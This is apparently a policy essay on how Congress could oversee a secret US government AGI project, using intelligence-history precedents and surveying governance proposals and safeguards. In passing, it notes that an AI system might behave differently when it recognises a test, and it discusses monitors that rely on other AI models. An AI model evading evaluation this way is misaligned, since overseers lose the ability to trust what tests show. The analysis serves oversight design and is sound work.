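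It is also unclear which congressional committees would oversee the project. The duty to keep the intelligence committees informed covers only intelligence activities, so the Pentagon or the Energy Department could describe AGI development as weapons research or science and report to other committees, if it reported at all. Whistleblowers would have the same problem because the special route for urgent complaints also covers only intelligence activities. In 2019 the Justice Department used that limit to keep a complaint from Congress.

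### The double black box

Deeks, a law professor, uses the phrase "double black box" for AI that operates inside a secret national security program. Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing what officials do. The AI adds a second obstacle because even its programmers generally cannot trace why it made a particular recommendation. In Just Security, Deeks argues that this makes it harder to judge whether a decision was lawful, whether it was wise and who was at fault.

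A government lawyer overseeing the project might not know what data a contractor had used to train the system. A legislator might not know that AI had written a key intelligence report, and so would not think to ask about its errors. Congress's usual reporting rules assume separate events, such as a covert operation or a strike. Patel points out that an AI system may be running all the time, which leaves Congress to decide which of its many outputs should be reported.

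Human officials can be opaque too. James Clapper gave two explanations for the same false answer to Congress, and nobody can examine his memory to learn which was true. An inspector with a copy of an AI system could run experiments that are impossible with an official, such as asking it the same question a thousand times, then changing one detail to see whether the answer changes. The results would be useful only if the inspector had the version in use and it behaved the same way during the test as it did at work. Developers cannot assume that a system will behave the same way in both settings.

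### What would be harder to hide

One lower-level NSA manager at a time looked after SHAMROCK, but an AGI project would probably need enormous data centers, which take up land and draw a lot of power. Local officials and utility companies might know about a site before most of Congress did.

The spending could also attract attention. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) says that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each used about 0.4 percent of national output a year, which it equates to $100 billion today. A project on that scale would nearly double the entire US intelligence budget, national and military, which was $106.3 billion in fiscal year 2024. But if private companies paid for the data centers and the government only took control of part of their work, much less of the cost would appear in the federal budget.

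A data center training a secret model may look the same from outside as one serving ordinary customers. Better training methods could also reduce the computing power a project needs.

Outsiders can compare a classified AGI project with public AI models, whereas nobody had a similar comparison for the CIA's drug experiments. Researchers can test commercial models for dangerous abilities and ask whether officials have planned for similar abilities in secret systems. Deeks also thinks public views about commercial AI can influence which tools companies build and the government later buys.

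The comparison would be less useful if secret systems moved far ahead or developed along different lines. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a classified branch of AI is permanently separating from the commercial one because it uses different data and follows different rules. The concern in NSPM-11 about a gap in the public's favor is evidence against a broad government lead in mid-2026, but weaker evidence against a lead in one narrow field, such as analyzing intercepted messages.

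Complete logs might be the greatest advantage. Sidney Gottlieb's staff avoided writing down how they approved drug tests, and nobody takes notes at some of Congress's most sensitive briefings. Software can record every instruction an AI system receives, every file it opens and every action it takes. An inspector could then reconstruct an operation without relying on anyone's memory.

Someone would still have to decide what to log and who could delete the logs. The FBI, for example, left some uses of a filter out of its count of searches for Americans. Millions of AI agents would also produce more text than any human staff could read. Inspectors would need other AI systems to search it, and would have to establish that those systems were reliable.

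### How fast oversight would fall behind

Much oversight follows a yearly calendar, from Congress's budgets to the FISA court's review of Section 702. AI is changing faster than that. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. On newer, harder tasks, public models had reached up to 27 hours.

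If that pace continues, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table applies this formula to some deadlines and delays in existing oversight, assuming a starting length of 27 hours.

| Time that passes | Growth | 27-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks (deadlines for an urgent complaint) | 1.1 times | 31 hours |
| 180 days (review of a FISA court opinion for release) | 3.1 times | 84 hours |
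| 9 months (delay of the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard) | 5.7 times | 153 hours |
| 12 months (a yearly review) | 10 times | 272 hours |

If a warning took nine months to reach Congress, it would describe a system that could do tasks lasting less than one working week, while its successor could already do tasks lasting almost four. After a year's delay, the successor could do tasks lasting nearly seven weeks. These estimates depend heavily on how fast task length doubles. If it doubled every seven months, it would grow only 3.3 times in a year.

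The calculation becomes unreliable over much longer periods. Several programs begun after 2001 stayed secret for four years, and over that period the formula gives growth of about 10,000 times, which is more an artifact of the formula than a realistic estimate for AI.

METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and the newer ones have answers testers can check. Succeeding half the time is far less reliable than most important jobs require. The measure doesn't cover whether a system is honest, whether it stays under control, or what its owners use it for. A tenfold increase in task length therefore doesn't mean a tenfold increase in danger. A secret project might also progress faster or slower than public models.

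AI progress would also make some kinds of oversight outdated faster than others. A safety test from a year ago may provide little information about the model now in use, while a rule that officials need a warrant to read Americans' messages would make as much sense as it did then.

### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

People who want a government AGI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the Army's secret program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Aschenbrenner writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the program, and that the country should not repeat that secrecy. He is right about nearly everyone in Congress. Harry Truman, who became vice president in January 1945, learned the details only after Franklin Roosevelt died that April and he became president, but his predecessor as vice president, Henry Wallace, had taken part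 in early decisions about the bomb.

The Manhattan Project's money came at first from funds under the president's control and then from Army budget lines with general titles. By 1944 the project needed more than officials could comfortably hide. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders in February and four senators in June. These seven, out of 531 members of Congress, helped get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. A few more House members learned of the project in 1945. By the end of that year it had cost about $2 billion.

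The Manhattan Project's size attracted notice. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant under construction at Hanford, in Washington State. He had the power to investigate, but when Secretary of War Stimson asked him to leave it alone, he agreed not to find out what the plant was for. A secret AGI project's data centers could likewise attract notice without revealing the project.

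Congress set up permanent controls a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved atomic work from the Army to a civilian commission and introduced the born-secret rule. It also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Congress later used the same words for its intelligence committees.

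This was much stronger than Congress's oversight of the CIA in the same years, and it made one committee clearly responsible for the subject. Abuse was still possible. The commission's 1947 memo on hiding radiation experiments came only months after the commission took over. The controls also came too late to affect how the country first used the bomb.

### Whether the intelligence record is the right guide

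Aschenbrenner's essay gives a serious reason to doubt that we can learn much about AGI from COINTELPRO or Stellar Wind. He thinks advanced AI will be above all a weapon, and that the closest comparison is control of the nuclear arsenal. The US military could already kill or overthrow almost anyone in the country, yet courts, elections, and officers who would refuse illegal orders have kept it under civilian control. He considers that chain of command safer than leaving such power to a company's unelected chief executive. Kuiken made a related argument when Axios asked him about losing control of AGI, saying he would rather the US government have it than China's.

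The comparison with private companies is the strongest part of this case. A company's board can fail too, and no congressional committee has a right to know everything an AI company does. Kuiken's answer is weaker, because preferring American to Chinese control doesn't settle who should oversee the Americans.

The nuclear comparison also assumes that officers could refuse an illegal order. Their refusal can stop the order only while officers are needed to carry it out, and Aschenbrenner himself expects AI to take over most of the work. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has few uses and would be impossible to use in secret, an AGI system could do almost any office job, and much of its work would leave no publicly visible trace.

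Chessen and Martell reject the weapon comparison. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology and prefer a public, civilian program like Apollo. They think secret, centralized development would concentrate power in a few hands and make the public suspicious of AI. Martell was the first head of the Pentagon office that is now the Super Intelligence Office, so he is not objecting out of hostility to military AI. Their alternative would still require some secrecy, since they also want to protect the most expensive models from theft.

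The nuclear record is probably the better guide to guarding an AGI system and deciding who may give it orders, but the intelligence record is more relevant to predicting what Congress and the courts would hear about its use. The system could read intercepted messages, draft reports and plan covert operations, and the officials using it would have the same reasons as earlier intelligence officials to withhold the details.

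## Designing oversight for a classified AGI project

Since early 2025, researchers have published several plans for supervising a government AGI project or avoiding the need for one. They differ mainly in who outside the project would learn what it was doing and whether those people could stop it.

### Plans for a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* has the most detailed design. It announces four priorities but lists only three: to keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, to stay able to abandon a race to AGI, and to plan early for what comes after it. It then proposes seven features:

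1. Rules that make technical staff report risks to the project's leaders, with protected ways to dissent.
2. Procedures for pausing work.
3. A supervising board.
4. Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. A division that tracks rivals and plans for crises.
6. Research on how to verify international agreements.
7. Limits on how far AI systems may run the project's own research.

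The board would consist of civilian technical experts with legal authority from Congress. Developers would have to submit a safety case to the board, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They would submit one before training a model, after the main phase of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Work could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, but senior staff would have to approve a pause of more than about an hour, partly to guard against sabotage.

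The proposal would be a strong check on unsafe development, but it would give outsiders little information. Reports would go to the board, executive officials and internal teams, and Congress would depend mostly on inspectors general. The board would also have little say over how the government used a system once it was safe. The paper suggests that the president appoint members with the Senate's approval, much as with nuclear safety regulators. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, a president could probably dismiss members who voted for a pause.

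*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), written for the firm Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. It proposes that several people independently approve major decisions, as in the nuclear chain of command, and that nobody be allowed to use a very persuasive AI system alone. Harris and Harris also want overseers to talk "directly and constantly" to researchers, because some AI companies use their policy teams as a "smokescreen" when dealing with the government. But they leave open which decisions count as major, how many people must approve them, and how the project's leaders would answer to voters. Requiring two signatures would stop one rogue official, but would be a weak check if both signers belonged to the same small circle.

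Deeks relies more on Congress. In Just Security, she proposes a law on high-risk national security AI modeled on the covert action statute, or at least regular reports to Congress. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Patel doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to judge what they would receive. Even if they did, Congress would have to pass a law or cut off funding to stop a project.

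O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would shift that burden to the president. Congress would ban most advanced AI from certain functions, such as domestic intelligence and criminal investigations, until it passed a law approving a particular system, its users and its safeguards. The approval could expire, or become void if officials broke its conditions. The main loophole is that agencies could develop and test systems without approval, and an AGI project could describe much of its work as testing.

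### Plans that avoid a secret national project

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy increases both the risk of losing control of AGI and the risk that a few people will control it. Some plans would therefore avoid a secret national project.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Shareholders could vote, and the host government could block dangerous products. Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced quickly, and suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously. If AGI development became classified, however, most shareholders would know little more about it than other citizens.

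Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project of the United States and eight other founding countries. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five partners. The founders' leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centers, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model. Foreign governments could therefore physically stop the work, which no congressional committee could do. Forethought acknowledges that the project would be more bureaucratic and harder to secure.

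*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes a Manhattan Project for AI and expects rival countries to restrain each other. If one country approached dominance through AI, a rival would threaten to sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, at worst, by bombing its data centers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that spies could miss a real advance or mistake ordinary work for a threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes.

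Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any AGI race dangerous, and that inspections and clearer limits would reduce the danger. That is a fair answer about war between countries, but deterrence would do little to stop a government from using AI against its own citizens. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge the risk of war to be high under both mutual sabotage and a US national project, and prefer an international ability to halt dangerous development.

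### Getting the facts to Congress

If the government built a national project anyway, Congress could add safeguards against the failures of earlier programs.

Congress learned of Reagan's arms sales to Iran ten months late, from the press. Reporting deadlines for an AGI project could depend on what the AI can do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests requiring a report every quarter, after each set increase in computing power (adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Congress could demand its own copy within 48 hours. That is feasible, since CRITIC, a government system for urgent warnings, cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Managers could postpone the test that would reveal a listed capability, but the quarterly report would still be due, and computing records could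 show that a test was overdue. A 2026 bill described in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* is weaker. It would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about serious AI incidents, but only after someone had reported them to the department.

Senator Rockefeller could not evaluate Stellar Wind because he was not allowed to consult experts. O'Keefe proposes a congressional AI office with cleared specialists, secure computers, and separate staff for the majority and minority parties. The executive branch could delay the office's clearances, which Congress would notice, or move important work into a compartment the office could not enter. To find such compartments, Congress could require a complete list of the project's compartments, as it does from intelligence agencies, and have auditors compare the list with the project's spending.

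The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took about nine months to reach Congress, partly because she controlled the instructions for delivering it. Researchers on an AGI project should be able to go straight to cleared committee staff. The existing standard for contractors, a "substantial and specific danger", may be impossible to prove in advance, so the law should protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Managers could still retaliate by ending someone's contract for an invented reason, so committee staff could interview everyone who left the project and look for a pattern.

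The president can dismiss inspectors general and members of the privacy board. Congress could instead create a watchdog in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot remove. If the project refused to let the watchdog's inspectors in, the watchdog could publish the number of refused requests without revealing any secrets. It could investigate but probably could not order a pause, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A board in the executive branch could order a pause, but the president could replace its members. Congress's most dependable way to stop the project is therefore to withhold money.

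### Checking what the project says

The FISA judges who approved surveillance of Carter Page could not tell what the FBI had left out. When an AGI project seeks approval for a new model, a cleared lawyer and a technical expert from outside the project should argue against approval, with full access to the test results. Managers could avoid a hearing by calling a decision routine, or hide unfavorable results from the lawyer and the expert. Auditors could check for both by comparing a random sample of past decisions with the underlying files.

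Software can make it detectable if someone destroys records, as Sidney Gottlieb did with the MKUltra files. It gives each log entry a short fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here hₙ is the new fingerprint and H is a function that makes it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same result. Changing one entry would therefore change every later fingerprint. By collecting the latest fingerprint each day, the watchdog could later tell whether someone had altered earlier entries, without having read any of them. Managers could still run secret work on computers that keep no logs. Inspectors could look for such work by comparing the logs with electricity use and using the tamper-evident cameras and chip checks that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss.

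The NSA chose which of its 54 claimed successes to make public. When Congress's experts test an AGI project's claimed benefits, they should therefore define success beforehand and pick the cases at random. They should also give the same tasks to the best public model, because the secret project's benefit is only what it adds beyond that model. If managers supplied a specially prepared model for the test, as they might, inspectors could detect the switch by comparing its fingerprint with that of the model in daily use. The comparison would not expose a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

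### Making authority and secrecy expire

SHAMROCK lasted 30 years without a vote in Congress. An AGI project's authority and money could instead expire every year unless Congress renewed them, so opponents could end the project by blocking a bill rather than passing one over a veto. An administration might attach the renewal to a defense bill that few members would reject. It might also rely on orders that outlast the law, as happened when Section 702 lapsed in 2026. Auditors could detect use of expired authority by tracing payments made after the deadline. The law would need to fund guards and safety staff even after a lapse, because an abandoned AGI system would be easier to steal.

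Automatic publication would help citizens learn about abuses that no one leaked. An outside archive could hold the project's approvals, test results and board votes, and publish them after, say, two years, without technical details that would help a rival. Agencies would probably seek exemptions or miss deadlines, as the government did with the FISA court's opinion of March 2026. A public index listing each sealed document's number and due date would let anyone see what was overdue.

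### A jump in capability that the project does not report

Suppose that in January a secret model passes a listed threshold because it can do most of the project's research without human help. The director fears a pause, calls the result inconclusive, and schedules another test for the summer. No researcher complains. With all the safeguards in place, the year might go like this:

| Month | What happens | What could go wrong |
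|---|---|---|
| January | The 48-hour deadline passes without a notice. The log records the test. | Staff ran the test on an unlogged computer. |
| February | The model speeds up the project's research. Congress knows nothing. | No report is due. |
| March | Inspectors see computing use rise faster than planned and ask why. | Managers blame routine experiments. |
| April | The quarterly report omits the January result. Congress's experts find the test in the log. | The log is in a compartment they cannot enter. |
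| May | They repeat the test, and the model passes. They tell the committees. | Managers supply an older model. |
| June | The board hears from the developers and an opposing advocate, then orders a pause. | The president replaces board members. |
| July–September | The committees question the director and draft conditions for renewal. | The majority party protects the president. |
| October | The project's money runs out unless Congress renews it. | Congress renews it inside a larger bill. |
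| Two years later | The archive publishes the January result and the board's vote. | The agency claims an exemption. |

Congress's experts find the omission after three months. In that time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 at the pace METR reported in November 2026. A researcher who complained in January could have shortened the delay to days, so direct complaints may be the most valuable safeguard in this case. Under present law, if the project counted as scientific research, Congress might be unable to find out before the next budget hearing.

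Adding checks helps less if they depend on the same access. Suppose the log review, the repeated test, the inspection of computing use and the complaint channel each had a 40 percent chance of exposing the omission. If they failed independently, the chance that all four would miss it would be 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. But managers who kept inspectors off the site could defeat the first three together, leaving only the complaint channel, which would have a 60 percent chance of missing it.

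### Objections and replies

Oversight would slow the project down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* accepts that its rules would delay AGI until researchers could show that much more advanced systems were safe. If a rival were three months behind, a two-month review would use up most of the lead. Most of the safeguards would not cause such delays, because work could continue while Congress read a notice or inspectors checked a log. Only the board's approvals and the expiry dates could stop the project, and the board could reserve long reviews for decisions that are hard to reverse. Harris and Harris also think that credible democratic oversight would help the United States win allies.

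More overseers would also mean more people who could leak to a rival. That is a good reason to keep a model's files and training methods from most of them and have them run tests on site, but a weaker reason to keep Congress from knowing what the model can do. Harris and Harris say everyone they asked agreed that the project's huge energy use would reveal it to adversaries, and they think Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated the leading American AI companies. Keeping the Manhattan Project from nearly all of Congress did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the bomb, from passing its design to the Soviet Union.

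Overseers might come to depend on the project for jobs and technology. Few people understand advanced AI, many of them might already work on the project, and an inspector who hoped to join them would have reason to be lenient. Congress could bar inspectors from taking jobs with the project for several years, and give the minority party its own experts. Inspectors who searched the project's logs with its own model would also be relying on the system they were supposed to check. They should use a model from a different developer and have people check a random sample of its work.
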